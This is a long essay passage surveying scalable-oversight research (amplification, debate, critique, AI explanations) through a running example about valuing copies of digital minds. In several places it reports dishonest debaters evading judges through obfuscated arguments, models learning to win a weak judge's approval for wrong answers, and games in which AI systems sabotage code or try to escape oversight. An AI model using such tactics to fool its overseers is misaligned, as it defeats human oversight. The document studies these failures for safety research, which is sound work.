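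The first person might be the official who has to choose between the million copies and the three hundred varied minds. The official might ask whether identical copies share one set of experiences, whether the value of separate experiences adds up, what each view implies about pain, what each option costs, and how bad a mistake would be. Someone on the next level then divides the question about shared experiences into smaller ones. Three levels down, someone who doesn't know that the case concerns digital minds might get Zuboff's body swap as a puzzle about surgery. The official gets back five short answers, one of which might be that identical copies probably have separate experiences.

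The official now understands why these five answers together favour one option. In Barrett and colleagues' terms, the official has a direct grasp of the last step but defers on each of the five answers. The group may have worked out what is wrong with the adviser's second premise even though no single member could explain it. Alex Zhu's guide to Christiano's ideas compares the people in a version of HCH with a shared memory to ants in a colony. Amplification therefore belongs partly to each response, because it gives the overseer more reasons than a bare verdict would, but the overseer has to take most of them on trust.

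A determined official could look further down. Each chain of questions from top to bottom passes through seven people, who worked for a total of an hour and three-quarters. But there are 15,625 chains, and the official could follow only a few.

A trained model leaves even less to inspect. Christiano and colleagues explain that training discards the division into sub-questions and the model will generally reach its answers in some other way. There are no notes from 19,531 people, only the latest set of questions and the model's answers to them. Even the person at the top may not take part, because Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict how that person would divide questions and combine answers, and use its predictions to produce the training data. *An overview of 11 proposals* describes a version in which the person also inspects the model as it changes, with the copies'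 help. The person could then examine the model's workings, but their understanding of those workings would depend partly on what the copies told them.

### How much should the overseer be allowed to read?

In 2018 the researcher William Saunders pointed out that discussions of iterated amplification mixed up two kinds of overseer. A *high-bandwidth overseer* has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the question as they can, and reads the answers that come back. A *low-bandwidth overseer* responds only to inputs from a limited list, and can pass other material to further copies without looking at it.

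The limit is a safety measure, since a misleading argument that corrupted one overseer could spread to the rest. Christiano guessed that a list of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and that one of 10³⁰ would probably be unsafe. A list of 10⁸ could hold every two-word phrase from a 10,000-word vocabulary (10,000² = 10⁸). Because many word combinations never occur in typical English, a list that size allows typical messages of about ten words, and a list of 10³⁰ allows about 38. The adviser's argument about the copies is 50 words long, so an overseer limited to ten could read its seven-word second premise but not the whole argument.

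Saunders also noted that if the list is finite, someone could record a person's response to every item and replace the person with the resulting table. Low-bandwidth overseers can therefore do only tasks that a collection of such tables could also do. Since a table has no understanding, approval from such a system cannot depend on anyone understanding the argument at the time.

People would have to understand the reasoning beforehand, when they decide how the system should divide questions. For philosophy, Saunders thought this would mean understanding philosophical reasoning well enough to write it down as an explicit procedure, which is the second route Dai listed in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Carlsmith argued that people need not settle philosophical questions in advance. But a low-bandwidth scheme would require them to settle how to answer such questions, which may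 be no easier.

A high-bandwidth overseer avoids this requirement and can use everything they know. But they are more exposed to misleading arguments, and the more copies there are, the greater the chance that one of them goes wrong.

### Can people do philosophy in short, separate pieces?

Both kinds of overseer depend on dividing the work, and Dai doubts that people can divide it without losing important knowledge. A good translator, for example, draws on knowledge that they cannot put into words and can use only when they see a whole sentence in context. Dai argues that understanding a request and knowing how to be helpful also depend on such knowledge. A sentence may be ambiguous in a way that only someone with the context would notice, so overseers who see only fragments will take requests too literally without realising it.

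Christiano accepts that the system would lose some abilities and proposes to divide tasks anyway. He suggests it could recover them from outside, for example by learning to use human translators well. He also tried a game in which two players argue about what a picture shows. One says it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, then supports this by describing the lines at the edge of an ear, and so on, until the players disagree about a single pixel that the judge can check. After three rounds, he believed that an honest player could win quite easily, and that even a task as intuitive as seeing could therefore be divided.

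Dai replies that outside sources do not solve the problem. If the system consults people on large pieces of a question, it may corrupt them, and if it consults them on small pieces, it will miss some of what they know. The picture game also depends on ending at a pixel that the judge can check. A dispute about the copies might end in a question such as whether copying a brain in severe pain makes things worse, which a judge can answer only with an intuition that the other side may not share.

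Zhu makes a more general argument for optimism. Difficult insights come from chains of smaller, easier ones, so anyone above some threshold of ability should be able to reach them given enough time. Zhu estimates that someone with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in two billion years. Defenders of dividing up the work can add that someone who studies a subject for a century also learns it one piece at a time.

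But that person remembers the earlier pieces, which change how they see the later ones, whereas people in HCH start fresh each time. Zhu relies on the shared memory for problems that require accumulated knowledge, though nobody could read much of it in 15 minutes.

Mathematics also suits this treatment better than philosophy does. If mathematicians define their terms precisely, one person can check a step in a proof without seeing the others. A philosophical argument can fail because a word changes its meaning between steps, which nobody who sees only one step can detect. Suppose one checker has to decide whether two experiences with the same content are the same experience. The checker takes this to mean the same kind of experience and says yes. Another has to decide whether there is only one experience if a million copies have the same experience. This checker takes "the same experience"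 to mean a single experience and also says yes. Both answers are reasonable, but together they seem to support the adviser's conclusion only because the phrase changed its meaning.

### What happened when people tried it

The research organisation Ought tested whether people can divide thinking in this way. Owain Evans, one of its researchers, said the experiments used human participants and no machine learning, to learn whether amplification, debate and related methods are viable.

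In the best documented of them, Ought (2020) used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of smaller claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw one step of the case and estimated how likely that step was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the group accepted a claim only if all its steps passed.

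The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When a case had two levels, the group accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so its accuracy was about 69%. But Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the data, and the result depended heavily on that choice. With a different pass mark and way of combining the judges' estimates, accuracy was 59%. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

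The judges' mistakes matter more for value arguments than the percentages do. Ought examined nine false claims that the judges accepted under one set of rules, and found that in eight cases the judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. In fact the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could respond only with quotations, and so couldn't say directly that evidence was missing. An argument from identical content to a single experience has a similar gap, which a judge would have to notice.

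Judges also rejected true claims when the support was spread over whole paragraphs and no short quotation conveyed it. Much of the support for a moral view is spread out in a similar way, because it depends on how well the view fits many examples at once.

In an earlier experiment in 2018, run with input from Ought, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical problems in relay, ten minutes each. They started 40 problems and solved four in a total of 48 hours of work, although one person would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each problem. The longest relay involved 41 people and still ended with a mistake in a single line of code. The organisers warned against reading much into the failures, because the participants were inexperienced and spread across too many problems.

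These experiments show that dividing an argument can help people reject some false claims, but they don't come close to showing that it works for philosophy. A two-level argument about a film review is far simpler than a six-level argument about consciousness. Ought could also check the judges' answers because an expert had read the whole review, but nobody has comparable access to the truth about the copies.

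### When each overseer supervises a stronger one

Amplification is one of several schemes in which people supervise a system that then helps to supervise a more capable one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often such a chain would hold. In their model, a trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a system stronger still. Every check has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply:

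P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Five checks that each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed only 59% of the time. But with fewer checks, each has to cover a larger gap in ability, so any task has a best number of checks.

To estimate the probabilities, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to stop it. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer, and with the best number of steps, they estimated these rates of success:

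| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two AIs argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot deliberate sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

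These numbers are not forecasts for real oversight. No people took part, the models deceived only because they were instructed to, and the calculation treats the checks as independent. The study also used models such as GPT-4o, which newer systems now far outperform. But the multiplication applies to any chain in which a failed check spoils everything after it. Ethics adds another difficulty, because nobody could measure p₁ there. The debate game used questions with known answers.

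A chain of this kind also does little to improve the human overseer's understanding. The overseer may understand why the first system deserves trust, but for every later system they can rely only on the previous system's assessment.

### Philosophers who grade AIs that grade their successors

In a July 2026 guest post for the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog proposed a chain of this kind for philosophy, which he calls the escalating ladder. Philosophers would design tests of philosophical skill and grade AI systems on them, and developers would modify the systems until they did somewhat better than most philosophers. Those systems would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after it. The graders would mark the quality of the reasoning and try not to reward agreement with their own views.

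The plan depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. His example of Parfit makes this plausible, but readers who admire Parfit usually know that other philosophers admire him too. A fairer test would compare how undergraduates and experts rank unsigned papers by doctoral students and professors. Even that would measure agreement with experts, not whether the papers were right.

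The games Engels and colleagues studied suggest that the premise holds for some tasks but not others. In Mafia, more capable models improved faster at detecting deception than at deceiving. In Backdoor Code, they improved faster at sabotage than at spotting it, though mainly because more of their sabotage worked, not because they hid it better. Nobody has made a similar comparison for philosophy.

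The ladder also requires that graders' ability to judge work above their own level not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next. Suppose philosophers score 100 on some scale of skill and can reliably grade work up to 110. If every generation can grade 10 points above itself, skill can keep rising without limit. But if the margin halves each time, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5, no system ever reaches 120. Bentham's Bulldog would find it a bit surprising if the advantage of recognising good work over producing it stopped abruptly, but a gradual decline would be enough to stall the plan.

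Greater philosophical skill may also not settle which view is right. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal Kantian might be just as good a philosopher as an ideal utilitarian. He replies that people already know some philosophical truths that no formal test could establish, and that whatever made this possible might work for AI too. He also suggests training several lines of AI graders and trusting the conclusions they converge on. Goldman's warning about advisers who are not independent applies here, since every line would begin with human philosophers.

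Even if this method worked, the philosophers would have assessed only the first generation themselves. An official who asked the fifth generation about the copies would learn its conclusion and that the fourth had rated its reasoning highly. The official might have good grounds for trusting the answer, but would be no better able to say what was wrong with the adviser's second premise.

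## Can debate and critique let people judge arguments they could not have made?

The official might do better with an AI that attacks the adviser's argument than with one that rates it. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a less capable judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI on questions that people cannot judge unaided. A debater trained to win will look for the weakest step in the other side's argument, so the judge may need to understand only that step.

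### How a debate works

In the simplest version:

1. Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A person decides which of them said the most useful true things.
4. One side's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each system better at winning.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One AI, Alice, recommends Alaska and another, Bob, recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins, and the judge never has to compare beaches or summer temperatures. The complete case for either place would branch into a huge number of points and counterpoints, but the debaters follow a single branch. In debate the opponent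 finds the right question to ask, which is the person's job in iterated amplification.

The scheme depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, honesty is the best way to win. They leave the question of where it holds to experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The first AI defends the function by tracing through it, and the second disputes one call to a library, a collection of ready-made code. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up.

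*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the hope that every answer people rely on will come down to a case in which "the human fully understood why that answer is correct". The software example falls short of that because the judge, in Barrett and colleagues' terms, has a direct grasp of only the disputed point and defers on everything the debaters left undisputed. The judge defers because the opponent would have attacked any weaker step, but that is a good reason only if the opponent is capable and wants to win.

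People may gain even this much understanding only during training. Irving and colleagues point out that a trained system can state its answer without a debate, in which case an official who consulted it would receive only a verdict. They also expect human time to be scarce, so a second model could learn to predict people's decisions and judge most of the training debates.

### What a limited judge can do in theory

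To study how much debate could help a judge, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple algorithm, *H*, which takes a question *q* and some statements and returns yes or no. *H* must run in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

With no help, *H* can answer only easy questions. If an AI can offer a statement *x* for *H* to check, the answer is yes whenever some *x* convinces *H*, much as a person can check a finished sudoku that they could not have solved. If an opponent can reply with *y*, the answer is yes only when some *x* convinces *H* whatever the reply. A longer debate continues the pattern, where ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every":

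∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, perfect debaters can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

In a small version of one of their examples, Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many lie in each half, and answers 15 up to 50 and 11 above. Bob knows that the second figure is too high, so he picks that half, and Alice has to divide it again. After about six steps, she is claiming that 91 is prime. The judge, who until then has only had to add small numbers, works out that 91 is 7 × 13. Doubling the range adds just one step, so debating a count of the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take about a hundred steps.

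The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake in applying *H*. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach this limit. The theorem also guarantees only that for each problem there is some judge who would make debate work, and a particular person may not be that judge. An official with a mistaken intuition about pain would be the wrong *H*, and perfect debaters would arrive at whatever conclusion that intuition supports.

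### Arguing the copies down to one premise

Suppose the public body has a second AI argue against its adviser. The adviser says that a million identical copies count as one life. The opponent attacks the second premise, that only content distinguishes one experience from another, rather than the costs or the engineering. It argues, as Bostrom does, that this premise has an absurd implication, that copying a brain in severe pain would create no further pain. The adviser accepts the implication but denies that it is absurd, because a second printing of a novel adds no second story. The opponent replies that nobody suffers in a printed story. They still disagree about whether copying the pain makes things worse.

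This invented exchange has already helped the official a good deal by drawing their full attention to a doubtful premise that took up half a sentence in the summary. But nobody can look up whether copied pain is worse in the way that a judge can look up a library's version.

If the official went with their own intuition, the debate would favour whichever side they already leaned towards, and a different official might choose the other. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, a habit known as *belief bias*. Irving and colleagues also worry about this, and ask whether debaters could talk people out of "initially wrong moral sentiments". They suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, training people to judge better, or finding out which questions people cannot judge. A vote would reduce the effect of one official's quirks, but not of a mistaken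 intuition that most people share.

Asking for more cases might help. The opponent can cite the copied pain, and the adviser could reply with Dai's hundred synchronised copies, where the extra copies seem to add little. The official could then ask which view fits more of the cases they feel sure about. Philosophers often argue this way, but it doesn't suit debate well, because debaters follow one line of argument and the support for a moral view is spread over many. Irving and colleagues suggest that one side could summarise all the considerations and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They think this works perfectly when the considerations combine as simply as addition, but are unsure about other cases. Moral intuitions can't simply be added up, because there are no agreed weights for them.

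The official could also refuse to pick a winner. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified, though if judges reward this too readily, debaters will learn to say that nobody can know anything. Here the official would get a conditional answer: run the million copies if identical experiences count separately, and the three hundred minds if they don't. This answer is useful because it shows the official that the choice depends on the copies being identical. The official can then ask whether each copy could listen to different music, which might let the public body act without settling the dispute.

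### When nobody can find the mistake

Debate works only if the honest side can find the faulty step. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters could avoid being caught by being evasive or ambiguous, so Barnes and Christiano changed the rules. One new rule, meant for AI debaters, lets an opponent question a copy of a debater saved earlier in the debate, which does not know what was said later. If the adviser let the phrase "the same experience" change its meaning between steps, the opponent could ask the earlier copy which meaning it had intended.

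They found no remedy for a tactic they call the *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, so they know at least one step is faulty, but the argument has too many steps for either to find it. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which a dishonest debater could also say about a long argument that is sound.

They illustrate this with the number RSA-2048. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so it must have smaller factors, but finding them is far beyond anyone's ability. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which, because anyone who could always tell would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring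 is much harder than testing for primes, but they had no such answer to the physics arguments.

Spot checks by the judge do not help much either. If one step in a thousand-step argument is wrong and the judge checks 20 steps at random, the judge will miss the error 98% of the time. The faulty argument will therefore pass almost as often as a sound one.

Barnes and Christiano trace the problem to experts relying on concepts and experience that laypeople lack. An expert can therefore be justifiably 90% sure of many answers without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that a calculation that is short for an AI may be far too long to write out in a form people can judge. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion supported by an argument whose individual steps people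 understand, however long it was. They now think the argument has to be fairly short, or robust enough to survive several mistakes, and that many important decisions have no such argument behind them.

The adviser's argument has only three premises, too few for a mistake to be hidden in this way. But a policy for every kind of digital mind might rest on hundreds of linked judgments, and an opponent could correctly sense a mistake without being able to locate it. In ethics, the debaters might not even agree that there is a mistake.

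### Asking for probabilities instead of mistakes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve the problem by changing the opponent's task. In *prover-estimator debate*, one AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then choose a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and say whether that probability is too high or too low. The two repeat the process with the chosen claim, and a person judges the last claim.

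Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, but holds that they are not all true. Whichever claim the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If the prover uses the same tactic in the next round, the error falls to about one point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so it gains almost nothing by hiding a mistake that it can't find either.

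Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can on average beat a dishonest prover without vastly more computing power. But the estimator's work grows quickly with *q*, the number of claims in each round, because the bound contains a factor of 2 to the power of 3*q*. That factor is 512 for three claims and more than a billion for ten, so the method is practical only when each round has few claims.

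An honest prover, for its part, must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly and must have a *stable* argument. If no single claim has more than a probability ε of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

and a stable argument is one with a small ρ. Suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of those favourable studies to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If a conclusion needs every one of its premises, ρ equals the number of premises. The adviser's argument is of this kind. If each of its three premises has a 10% chance of being wrong, the argument could have up to a 30% chance of failing. A chain of a hundred moral premises would be hopelessly fragile, while a moral view that fits many separate cases might be more like the drug studies.

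An honest prover that has only unstable arguments will lose even when it is right, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept as erring on the side of safety. Three co-authors later found and corrected an error in how their main theorem defined stability. The corrected theorem still relies on people to judge the last claim accurately. In the case of the copies, that claim is whether copied pain is worse, so the official would face the same clash of intuitions even with a better way of reaching it.

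### Did the judges lack information or ability?

Irving and colleagues had no AI system that could out-argue people in general, so they proposed replacing "thinks better" with "knows more" by letting the debaters see something hidden from the judge. This makes experiments easier to run but changes what they test. The judge in these experiments needs someone to reveal the missing information, but the competence gap is more like a lack of ability, where a judge may have all the information and still be unable to evaluate it.

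In their first experiment, an AI judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Many of the successful lies passed off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so the honest one could not show a gap where an 8 would have had a line. Ought's opposing experts, who could present only quotations, had much the same difficulty.

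Later researchers used questions about long passages that the judge could not fully read. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) review this work. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two rounds of debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Debate did better when skilled people were debating, but not when GPT-4 was. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. The advantage shrank when judges could also see the passage, so some of it probably came from debaters finding the relevant evidence.

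Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested differences in ability more directly, using weak AI judges and stronger AI debaters on mathematics, code and logic. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. All these results come from older models, and current systems argue far better. Still, the pattern is a reason to give less weight to successes in which the judge mainly lacked information.

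### Contested facts and moral questions

Two more recent studies tested whether debate helps people who start with strong or mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge 121 factual claims about the disease. The AI debaters had scientific sources that the judges lacked, and judges could question them between rounds. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as work on mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. In both studies, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer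 about half the time.

| Experiment | Help the judge received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

An opposing debater seems to protect judges from a persuasive adviser who is wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when a single adviser argued for a false one. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser and in 8.6% of debates. For sceptical judges, debate beat the single adviser by only 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

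The judges in Rahman and colleagues' study lacked information. Carro and colleagues meant to test ability instead, and gave their debaters no secret sources. But their questions included whether supersonic airliners had ever existed, and people who get that wrong lack a fact that anyone could understand once told. Judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time after the debates. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

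Judges may also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that changing how one side argued, without changing the underlying evidence, shifted people's verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average.

None of these questions was moral, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, with a weaker AI model as the judge. They asked each debater model for its own view several times beforehand, in different words, and dropped the questions on which any model was inconsistent. Because the questions had no agreed answers, they could not measure whether debate made the judge more accurate. Models won more often when they defended the view they had given beforehand.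 But when another model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated the ones that went against a debater's own view as better. When debaters could choose a side, they tended to pick the one the judge seemed likely to favor, based on the judge's description.

Carro and colleagues take the first finding as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard. The finding may show that models argue better for what they believe, but their beliefs can be wrong. If the adviser and its opponent both learned from their training text that identical copies count once, whichever one defends that view may have an advantage with any judge. The debate would then pass their shared bias on to the judge, much as Goldman's non-independent experts would.

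### Is one critique enough?

A critique is a simpler form of the same help, in which one AI points out flaws in another's work and the overseer decides. As Elasky and colleagues report, Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that AI critiques help people notice flaws in summaries and in code written by AI, though the critics also invent flaws. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise, so an overseer needs models to get better at criticism at least as fast as their work gets harder to criticise.

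Elasky and colleagues compared critique with debate using AI judges weaker than the model whose answers they judged. The judges saw the whole problem, either a programming task or a visual puzzle, and the stronger model's answer. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and both sides argued. This improved the judges' decisions in three of five model pairings, mostly because they approved fewer wrong answers. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and the later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

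In all three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked the answer much less often once a critic had joined in, treating its disagreement as testimony. With only five pairings, this explanation is tentative, but the danger it describes is familiar. An official who counts a critic's rejection of the adviser's second premise as one vote against is relying on a second verdict. To use the critique properly, the official would have to work out whether the premise implies that copied pain adds nothing.

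An AI trained on a judge's decisions can also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy fell as its rewards rose. Adding a critic kept the judge about as reliable as before. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. But in early trials critics learned to win by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited them to 150 words or fewer, which they acknowledge leaves less room for a clear explanation. This trade-off would be worse for arguments about values, since an objection like Bostrom's takes some space to explain to someone who hasn't heard it before.

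Results from AI judges also don't reliably predict how people would do. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, debate helped people but had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could have been due to chance.

### What did the judges understand afterwards?

Researchers have mostly measured whether judges reach the right verdict. Rahman and colleagues asked their judges to justify each decision in writing, but their main results concern accuracy, confidence and changes of belief.

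One of Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments comes closest to a transfer test. Judges read a debate about one matter, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, and then answered a question about another, such as whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as judges whose question was the one debated. This is weak evidence for Carro and colleagues' conclusion that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing. A judge could also have answered the crash question correctly just by learning that supersonic airliners once carried passengers, without following the debate's reasoning.

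None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments required judges to explain the winning argument unaided or to spot a faulty version of it. On such a test, an official who had judged the debate about the copies would probably be ready for questions about copied pain, because the debate ended on that subject. But debaters follow only one line of argument, so the official might never have heard of Zuboff's body swap, and so be unable to explain why anyone would accept the adviser's premise.

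## Do AI explanations make people judge better, or only more confidently?

Debate and critique need a second AI, or a second copy of the first, to look for mistakes, but many overseers have only one AI's answer and its explanation. The official might see the adviser's recommendation with its three premises underneath. The hope is that explanations will expose bad answers, because the reasons given for a wrong answer should look wrong too.

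But a plausible explanation can lead someone to accept a wrong answer. *Over-reliance* means following an AI's wrong answer when the person would have done better alone. *Under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring an AI's correct answer. Measures that reduce one often increase the other, so an experiment needs to track both. It should also measure confidence separately from accuracy, since people can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

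Experiments of this kind test people while the AI's help is on the screen, so they don't measure how well people could do later without it.

### Which parts of an AI's answer help?

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to decide whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from real answers given in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had assessed each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

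The researchers also trained an AI fact-checker, which works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for material that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. It selects word-for-word quotations as evidence.
4. It explains whether the evidence supports each claim, and judges the claim.
5. It judges the sentence as a whole.

The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common judgment. The AI's confidence figure was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this judgment.

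The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while people recruited online and working alone averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than people were. Letting a majority vote of people decide those 280 sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then studied what help to give people on the sentences that the AI was unsure about. They compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw a different selection from the AI's output. These are the results for three of the groups on the 280 sentences:

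| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgments | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the other two figures) | 69.8% |

Showing people evidence without the AI's reasoning or judgments raised their overall accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%, and was the only form of help that improved it significantly. (The starting figure is 69.3% in one of the paper's captions, but 67.3% in the appendix, which also fits the breakdown.) People who also saw the reasoning and judgments did best when the AI was right, but much worse than people working alone when it was wrong. They over-relied on the AI despite an on-screen warning that its output could be misleading.

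If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, then

accuracy = p × accuracy when the AI is right + (1 − p) × accuracy when the AI is wrong

For evidence alone, this gives 0.605 × 79.3% + 0.395 × 64.0% = 73.3%.

The best way to present the AI's work therefore depends on *p*, so anyone deciding how much of an AI's opinion to show an overseer needs some idea of how often the AI is right. If the figures in the table held for other sentences, adding reasoning and judgments would work better than evidence alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. They might not hold, because people find some sentences easier than others.

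The other groups help separate the effects of each part. Search results alone made little difference, with accuracy at 68.7%. A judgment with a confidence figure, without evidence or reasoning, also caused significant over-reliance, but a judgment alone did not. One group saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, much like a debate with one turn each. These people did not over-rely on the AI, but they also gained nothing when it was right, and their overall accuracy was 64.9%. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored these outputs, which contained about twice as much text as the next longest form of help.

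The success of showing people only evidence may be less impressive than it seems. Jain and colleagues counted the AI as wrong whenever its final judgment was wrong, even if the quotations it had found were accurate and useful. People who saw only the evidence may have avoided the AI's mistakes because it made them later, in its reasoning.

In a follow-up experiment, people with evidence voted on the 280 sentences while the AI decided the rest, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they reported results on, which could make the method look more accurate than it is.

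### What changed with practice and pay

In a later round, when many participants had more experience of fact-checking, evidence no longer gave people a significant advantage. People working alone judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, significantly more than the 70.0% for people who saw everything, including judgments and the confidence figure.

Help that improves a beginner's judgment can therefore harm a more skilled person's. Jain and colleagues call the right combination of people and AI a "moving target". They needed correct answers to discover that their participants had improved and that the full output had become harmful.

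They also tested whether money would make people more careful, by offering a bonus equal to an hour's pay to anyone who reached 80% accuracy. Among people without help, accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments still over-relied on it, so lack of effort was probably not the only problem.

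### Did explanations help, or did people just follow a better AI?

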